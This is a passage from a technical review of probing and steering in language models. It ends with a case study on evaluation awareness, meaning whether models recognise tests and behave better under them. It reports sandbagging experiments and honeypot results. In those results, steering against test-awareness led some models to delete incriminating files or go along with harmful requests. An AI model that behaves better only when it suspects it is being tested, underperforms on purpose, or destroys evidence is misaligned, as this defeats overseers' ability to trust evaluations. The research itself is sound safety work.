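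Jayabahu gives the 0.3% bound for the smaller pushes and notes that it applies to one condition at a time. A bound that covers all eight conditions replaces 0.05 with 0.05/8, which gives 0.5%. Both bounds assume that the trials are independent. If the trials were ten near-copies of each of 100 prompts, the 0.3% bound could rise to as much as 3%.

When some answers do change, the confidence interval shows which effects remain possible. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't, they computed the mean difference between the two cases within each question. They then removed the resulting direction at every layer and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer on new questions.

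| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches before removal | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that removing the first two directions had no effect and that a direction's AUROC predicts whether removing it matters. The Llama result supports this, because its interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points. The smallest model's interval includes a fall that large, so removal may have worked equally well there. Switches fell by 27% in Qwen 7B, and the same percentage fall in the smallest model would be 6.5 points, just outside its interval. Whether the smallest model's result counts as a null therefore depends on whether the fall is measured in points or as a percentage.

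Comparing the three models also can't isolate the effect of the direction's quality, because the models differ in other ways. A direction in Qwen 14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed removing it to stay within their budget.

The study included a positive control, a test of the same method on a case where it should succeed. The procedure found a direction for whether the user had objected at all, with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. This shows that the procedure can find a direction, but not that removing one can change a given model's behaviour. A control for removal would remove a direction already known to affect the model's answers.

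Aamir and Bin Adil also found that running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten. That much noise could easily hide a five-point effect, so they ran everything at full precision.

Small samples are a bigger problem in Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. From the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Using directions from older probes of the same model, Kirin then tried to make more answers correct. The seven methods were:

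- the probe's weights
- a rescaled version of those weights
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained networks that each produced a push

The pushes changed the outputs, but none reliably improved accuracy. Most of these tests used 6 to 12 tasks. In the best-documented one, the model gave 23 correct answers out of 48 with a trained push, 22 with a random push and 21 with none. Even if the samples were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the trained and random pushes would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Most pushes were also tiny, changing each number in the activation by about 0.0003 on average. Kirin therefore limits its conclusion to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried.

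The number of correct answers may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Kirin found that a few facts about the question, together with the model's confidence in its words, predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. If the probe partly detects hard questions, pushing along its direction won't make them easier. That information might still affect how confident the model sounds, which this experiment didn't measure.

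### A weak direction or a weak push

Probe weights are often poor steering directions, so a null result along them is weak evidence that the property doesn't affect generation until the researcher has tried other directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces some failures to the way the probe was fitted. Probes without a penalty on large weights could predict their targets but failed when used for interventions. Probes with a penalty, chosen by how well they worked as interventions, largely succeeded. Their directions were also nearly the same as those found by distributed alignment search, which learns from the interventions themselves.

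A null result is much easier to interpret if steering along a second direction does change the output. Jayabahu also fitted a probe on ally trials alone, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same. On rival trials, this probe ranked the bits almost exactly backwards at the last layer of the reward-trained model, with an AUROC of 0.006. But its direction had a much stronger steering effect than the accurate probe's when Jayabahu compared them at layer 32 of the instructed model, on rival trials where the true bit was 1. As the steering strength varied, the accurate probe's direction produced between 37% and 52% truthful answers, while the ally-trained probe's direction produced between 16% and 93%.

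A push at that layer, token and strength could therefore change the answer, and the weak effect was specific to the accurate probe's direction. Perhaps the layers after 32 mostly use the answer the model is about to give, and the true bit is left over from an earlier step. Jayabahu doesn't draw this conclusion, because applying the same push on every trial may bias the model toward one of the two bits.

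A null result may also mean that the push along the probe's direction was too weak. In a reward-trained Qwen 14B, the accurate probe's direction had no effect at 1.09 times the typical activation length, but at 2.18 times it made 57% of the answers truthful on trials where the true bit was 1. A researcher who stopped at 1.35 times, the maximum for Gemma, might have reported a null. However, an effect from a push as large as 2.18 times is weak evidence of what the model normally does.

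### The wrong layer or token

Jayabahu repeated the comparison at five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma. Strong pushes along either direction completely controlled the answer at layer 24 but had little effect at layer 40, so testing only layer 40 would have missed both effects.

Swapping the whole activation for one from a matched text is a good first test of whether a given layer and token affect the answer. In Jayabahu's experiments, this flipped every answer, so something at that position had an effect, though not necessarily the true bit.

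Even at the right position, a direction may have only a small effect. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) first confirmed by such an exchange that a position affected the output, then pushed activations there along linear directions. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the push but never met the study's criterion, so reporting only that the method failed would have hidden a real effect.

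### Spare copies

A removal experiment can fail because it leaves another copy of the property behind. When Jayabahu removed one direction from the reward-trained Gemma, the model's answers stayed the same, but a newly trained probe still read the bit perfectly. Removing up to eight directions didn't completely hide the bit either. Jayabahu therefore treats the unchanged answers as uninterpretable.

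*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) shows how copies can also make an edit fail when it changes a property instead of removing it. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, editing the activation until the probe's prediction changes won't affect the model's output.

They found signs of such copies in BERT by estimating how much information each half of an activation contains about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), and the whole activation contained 2.7. If the halves held entirely different information, the whole would contain at least 4.8 nats, so about 2.1 nats must be present in both.

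Their remedy is to hide a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so that it can't rely on one copy of the information. They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall", where the missing verb is singular or plural depending on the grammatical structure. Edits based on ordinary probes for word depth had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb. Hiding 40% of the activation during training made the effect much larger. The new probes also revealed effects in some models where earlier methods had found none. However, such edits can change more of the activation, so they should be compared with random edits that change it by the same amount.

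The usual L2 penalty gives a linear probe some of the same protection. If two identical copies need a combined weight of 1, the penalty is 1² = 1 when the probe uses only one copy and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when it splits the weight equally. The mean difference also includes every copy in the same vector, as long as that copy's average differs between the groups. Neither method captures copies at other tokens.

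### Readable first, causal later?

Another possibility is that models first learn to represent a property and only later learn to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks were four kinds of controlled answer-choice problem. Xun measured three things:

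- how well a linear probe read the target property
- how well the model's own answer score, the logit of the designated answer minus that of its closest rival, matched the correct labels
- how much a push of length 1 along the probe's direction changed that answer score, compared with random pushes

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The answer score's AUROC rose much more slowly, from 0.524 to 0.909 over all of training in the largest model. The push had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the five significant effects were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would be significant by chance, so five is weak evidence of any effect.

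The data don't establish the order claimed in the paper's subtitle, that representations "become readable before they become causal". The probe was already near its maximum at the first checkpoint, so no property could have become causal first, and most never became causal by this measure.

The test also became weaker during training. In the largest model, the typical component of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 went from 26 times this component to less than half of it. The largest average effect in any combination was 0.016 logits, smaller than the typical effect of a random push in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033). Xun reports that the other strengths tested also had no effect in the null cases, so the push being too small is a less likely explanation. The probe's weights may still have been a poor direction to push along.

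Xun limits the main claims to Pythia. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2, another family of open models, gave similar but smaller results, which counted as "weak" under Xun's preset rules. The tasks were also much narrower than free text, so the results are limited evidence about when a model starts to use an author's party.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured something different: how sensitive a model's prediction loss is to the directions that a probe reads. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to an activation, and U holds perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the probe's subspace, they compute

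share of sensitivity = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

They compared this share with that of a random subspace of the same size, and subtracted the same measure for a probe trained on random labels. They tracked 12 properties, such as part of speech, in two Pythia models. The first peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 properties in one model and 9 in the other. The midpoint of the accumulated sensitivity came before that rise for only four properties in each model.

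This order is almost the opposite of Xun's, but a gradient measures the response to a very small change, whereas Xun tested one direction with a much larger push. Wang and colleagues warn that their measure isn't evidence that a model uses a property. It could still be useful before steering, since low sensitivity along a direction suggests that a small push will do little.

Word frequency is an example of how hard it is to tell whether a model uses a property that probes can read. The models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at training step 128 or 256 and then moved away from them, but probes could still read word frequency for the rest of training. This could mean that the models stopped using the information, or that they used it differently. The larger model may have gone on using it in combination with context, because its loss later became more sensitive again to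 the directions the probes used.

### Separating idleness from a weak test

The evidence that a model encodes a property without using it is strongest when the output doesn't vary with the property. In Xun's largest model at step 1,000, the probe was nearly perfect, but the model's own answers scored barely above chance. The model contained information that wasn't helping it answer, and this was clear without an intervention. Ravichander and colleagues' networks are a similar case, because using tense didn't help them in training.

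Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma is the best evidence that a steering test can be too weak. The model gave rivals the wrong bit on every trial, which it could not have done without using the true bit somewhere. A probe decoded this information perfectly, yet steering had almost no effect on the model's answers. The null result therefore rules out only a large effect on the chosen answers from that direction, at that layer and those strengths.

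Exchanges between matched texts can separate these explanations. The researcher exchanges the whole activation, then only the property's component, and then everything except that component. Suppose that changing the text changes the output by 40 points. The results might look like this:

| Whole activation | Property's component | Everything else | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong layer or token, or effects that cancel |
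| 40 | 0 | 40 | The component is idle at this position |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | The model needs both parts to change together |
| 40 | 35 | 35 | Either part is enough, so removing one may do nothing |

The second row is the evidence that the model doesn't use the probed direction, but it should be checked by training a new probe on the rest of the activations. If the new probe can still read the property, the model may be using another copy there. If it can't, and the texts are well matched, the effect probably comes from some other difference between the texts.

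The zero in that row must also be estimated precisely. If the 95% interval for the component's effect runs from −2 to 2 points, the component accounts for at most about 5% of the 40-point total effect. If the interval runs from −20 to 20, the component could account for up to half. The researcher should decide before the experiment how small a share would count as idle.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) is a good example of how to report null results. Its steering test failed a check of the experimental setup, so the paper reports the result as uninterpretable rather than negative. In a later experiment, exchanging a model's internal state greatly changed which answer the model mentioned next in its reasoning, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the exchange. The paper still doesn't conclude that the final answer is insensitive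 to that state, because it didn't define in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter.

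## A full case: whether the model takes a text to be a test

Before releasing a language model, developers test it on prompts such as exam questions or invented situations that tempt it to cheat. The results are informative only if the model behaves similarly with real users. Test prompts are rarely labeled as tests, but an odd format or an implausibly convenient temptation can reveal that they are, so whether a text is a test is an implicit property. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better because it represents a text as a test, its test results will overstate how safe it is in use.

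### Does behaviour differ between tests and real use?

The total effect of this property is unusually hard to measure, because any prompt a researcher writes for an experiment is a test. Researchers can make prompts look more or less realistic, or compare tests with records of real use, but those records also differ from tests in topic and stakes.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is its public report on how it tested the model. To look for unstated awareness of being tested, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. In audits where another model invented difficult situations, 7.6% of Claude's turns showed some awareness of being tested, mostly without stating it. In about 2,700 turns of coding work inside the company, seven did (0.3%). But unlike ordinary coding, the audits included threats of shutdown and discoveries of wrongdoing,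 and Anthropic warns that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes real use.

The evidence that behaviour differs is weaker. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that evoked the most unstated awareness and the rest. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

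What models write about tests is more closely related to their behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 1,000 responses by an early version of that model to honeypots, which are invented situations with a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Almost no response both mentioned a test and took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence. Crude scenarios could explain this, since they may be both easier to recognize as tests and easier to refuse. Written statements may also become less reliable evidence of awareness as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic has tested at this.

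### A test, or only the format of one?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B from very simple texts in which a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the answer is yes or no. The probe's direction is the mean difference between the activations at the two answers. On a separate dataset about testing and deployment, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

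These baselines are rather easy to beat, because neither length nor a count of special characters fully captures the layout of a benchmark question. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure. The probe also misclassified some real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from source in Llama 3.1 8B. The usual kind of training data contrasts benchmark questions with real users' prompts, here matched for length. Devbunova had a language model rewrite the users' prompts in benchmark formats, for instance with four answer options, and added the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark. The table gives the share of each kind of text that the probes classified as tests:

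| Training data | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue openings | Users' prompts | Users' prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of text | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

A probe that detected only format would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, and the first probe's scores were almost exactly these. Rewriting users' prompts in formal academic language, without changing the layout, had practically no effect.

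*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) interprets the second row as evidence that probing recovers a genuine signal about context. That conclusion seems too strong. Devbunova tested the second probe on new examples from the same four sources it was trained on, so it could succeed by recognizing the sources. The 100% for dialogue openings supports this suspicion, because a single line of casual conversation contains little to suggest a test. Testing the probe on a benchmark entirely excluded from training would be a better check.

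The 94.5% is also an error only if the probe is meant to identify where a prompt came from. A question with four lettered options looks like a test, whoever asked it. If the model infers that it is being tested, a probe that reads this inference should classify the prompt as a test. As with a user's gender, the model's inference can differ from the true label, and only the inference can affect behaviour.

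The choice of training texts also matters in other ways. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 94% of prompts in a sandbagging dataset and all of those in an insider-trading dataset as tests, while neither of Devbunova's probes classified any prompt from two collections of harmful requests as a test. The two studies used different models and datasets, but their probes also learned different things. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions built from two wordings of this concept are much less alike than directions built from one wording and different examples. Changing the wording also changes which models appear more aware than others.

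There may be no single property to find. The LessWrong post *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* computed a mean difference between prompts saying that a program would grade the answers and prompts saying that a person would. Adding this difference to Qwen3.6-27B made the model's behaviour worse. A representation of being tested could therefore improve or worsen behaviour, depending on the kind of test.

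### Steering without a known effect

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to use their probes to undo sandbagging. They gave Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. They measured how much of the lost accuracy an intervention restored:

recovery = (accuracy after intervention − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

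Adding or subtracting the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%. Most of the best results came from features related to deception, testing or multiple-choice questions, but a feature for Japanese emoticons and cute text recovered almost 22%, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to evaluation awareness. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, though the sentence may simply counteract the instruction to underperform.

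The probes' failure has at least two possible explanations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use these representations to underperform on this task, which is plausible because it was explicitly told to underperform. The push may also have been too weak. The researchers knew what accuracy the model was capable of, but not whether a representation of being tested contributed to the drop in accuracy.

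Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, got a clearer response by measuring something closer to the direction itself. They built directions for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, each direction distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

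They then sampled three responses to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts. A language model scored from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, and the probe readings predicted the scores about as poorly as random directions did. This is only weak evidence that the readings and the scores are unrelated, because all the prompts came from one benchmark and nearly all the scores were the same.

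Pushing toward "evaluator" raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 0.2 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The strongest pushes were as long as a typical activation. Pushing the other way had little effect, but the scores were already so close to zero that they could hardly fall. These results show that the direction can make models mention tests, but not that it makes them behave more safely. A direction that merely made words about evaluation more likely could produce the same scores.

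### A model with a known answer

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by creating the effect themselves. They trained a model on documents saying that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds.) The documents also described a cue that always meant a test. They then used further training to reinforce the use of type hints in tests.

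The resulting model used type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering it toward deployment made it write code as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues computed the steering vector from the model before this training, using contrasting prompts about evaluators and real users. Heidari and colleagues later reused those prompts to compute their own directions.

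The built-in ground truth makes this a stronger causal test. The researchers knew that the total effect wasn't zero, so a failure would have meant a problem with the direction or the push. They also knew what the model did when deployed, so they had a target. For example, if a model uses type hints in 80% of tests and 20% of deployment tasks, successful steering should lower the first figure to about 20% and leave the second unchanged. Counting type hints is also far more objective than judging whether an answer is ethical. And because the vector predates the training, it can't simply be a direction for the new habit.

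The design makes the experiment less realistic. Hua and colleagues tried to make the training resemble how such behaviour might arise naturally, but it still taught the model an explicit rule linking tests to a harmless coding habit. A model that behaves more ethically in tests may have no such rule, and many representations could contribute to its behaviour, including some that also matter in real use. The experiment shows that this kind of steering can work when the link exists or, as Devbunova puts it, that such representations "can be induced and manipulated". It does not show that ordinary training produces the link.

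### What developers found by suppressing awareness

Anthropic has tried similar interventions on its own models, where nobody knows the right answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it chose 14 vectors that might represent being in a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Anthropic then steered against each vector at every token.

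| Test | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced mentions of tests, but most raised misaligned actions to no more than 5%, and some had no effect on them. Ten random features of the same length reduced mentions less and produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 responses, so the largest effects are unlikely to come from general disturbance. The size of those effects is less certain, because nine misaligned actions in 100 responses give a 95% interval of about 4% to 16%, and picking the best of 14 vectors exaggerates the figure. The research-sabotage result depends on one or a few of 50 responses.

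Anthropic also gave the random controls the same length as the ten real features, but the four vectors built from prompts had different lengths. It chose the steering strength to maximize visible effects without making the text incoherent, so matching the side effects of real and random vectors, as Luo and colleagues recommend, would have been a stricter comparison.

Even the steered model misbehaved less often on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and in some cases misbehaved more often than that. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

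A vector could affect behaviour directly or through the text:

representation → action; representation → "this appears to be a test" → action

Suppressing the representation also makes the model less likely to write that sentence, so the experiment doesn't separate the two routes. One example suggests that the sentence isn't always necessary. In one honeypot, a compliance scan was about to reveal that the model had shared company techniques with students. The unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test, while the steered model deleted them. But Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. Preventing the model from writing about tests, without changing its activations, would measure the second route more directly.

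The experiment on Claude Mythos Preview had better-matched controls. Anthropic built three vectors from pairs of prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from pairs with a similar sentence structure but unrelated content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. All the vectors had a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. This is much weaker than the strongest vectors Heidari and colleagues used.

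Suppressing the three vectors reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Deception of users and cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the control vectors had smaller or non-significant effects. The steered model still misbehaved less overall than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the effect sizes may not apply to the released version.

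In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, too, the increase came mainly from the model going along with harmful instructions, not from it pursuing harmful goals of its own. One explanation for this pattern is that the model is more cautious in tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a 2026 review of that model's system card, discusses the possibility that the model recognizes misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. It would then do the same with real users, and the test results wouldn't be misleading. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which explanation is right.

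To test whether a vector accounts for the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use, researchers can steer on realistic requests as well as on tests. Suppose a model cooperates with 2% of harmful requests in tests and 5% in real use, and that suppressing the vector raises the rate in tests to 5%. If the rate in real use stays at 5%, the vector accounts for the gap. If it rises to 8%, the gap is still three points, and suppressing the vector has only made the model less suspicious in both settings. The published experiments on Claude steer only in tests, so they can't distinguish these cases.

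### Grading the case

Judged by the five claims that a probed representation might support, the evidence is uneven:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | Probes separate tests from real prompts in many models, but benchmark format explains much of their success | Well supported for "looks like a test", much less so for "is a test" |
| It predicts the output | In an early Sonnet 4.5, features read from the prompt alone weakly predicted misaligned actions; in six open models, readings barely predicted mentions of tests | Weak |
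| It is sufficient to change the output | Steering changes mentions of tests, and in Claude it changes some misaligned behaviour more than control vectors do | Good for mentions, moderate for behaviour |
| It is necessary for the output | Steering toward deployment largely removed the difference that Hua and colleagues had trained into their model; the Claude experiments subtract a vector of chosen strength instead of removing the component | Some support in a specially trained model, little elsewhere |
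| It carries the text's own effect | None of these studies exchanges the representation between matched texts | Untested |

The second verdict could be even weaker, because readings from the prompt can only explain differences between honeypots, and the honeypots also differ in how blatant the misconduct is.

To test the last claim, a researcher could take two conversations that end in the same request, one with signs of a test and one without, swap the component for being tested between them, and compare how often the model complies. For Claude, there may be little total effect to divide up, since the differences in behaviour seem small. The model that Hua and colleagues trained is a better place to start, because its behaviour is known to depend on whether it is being tested.
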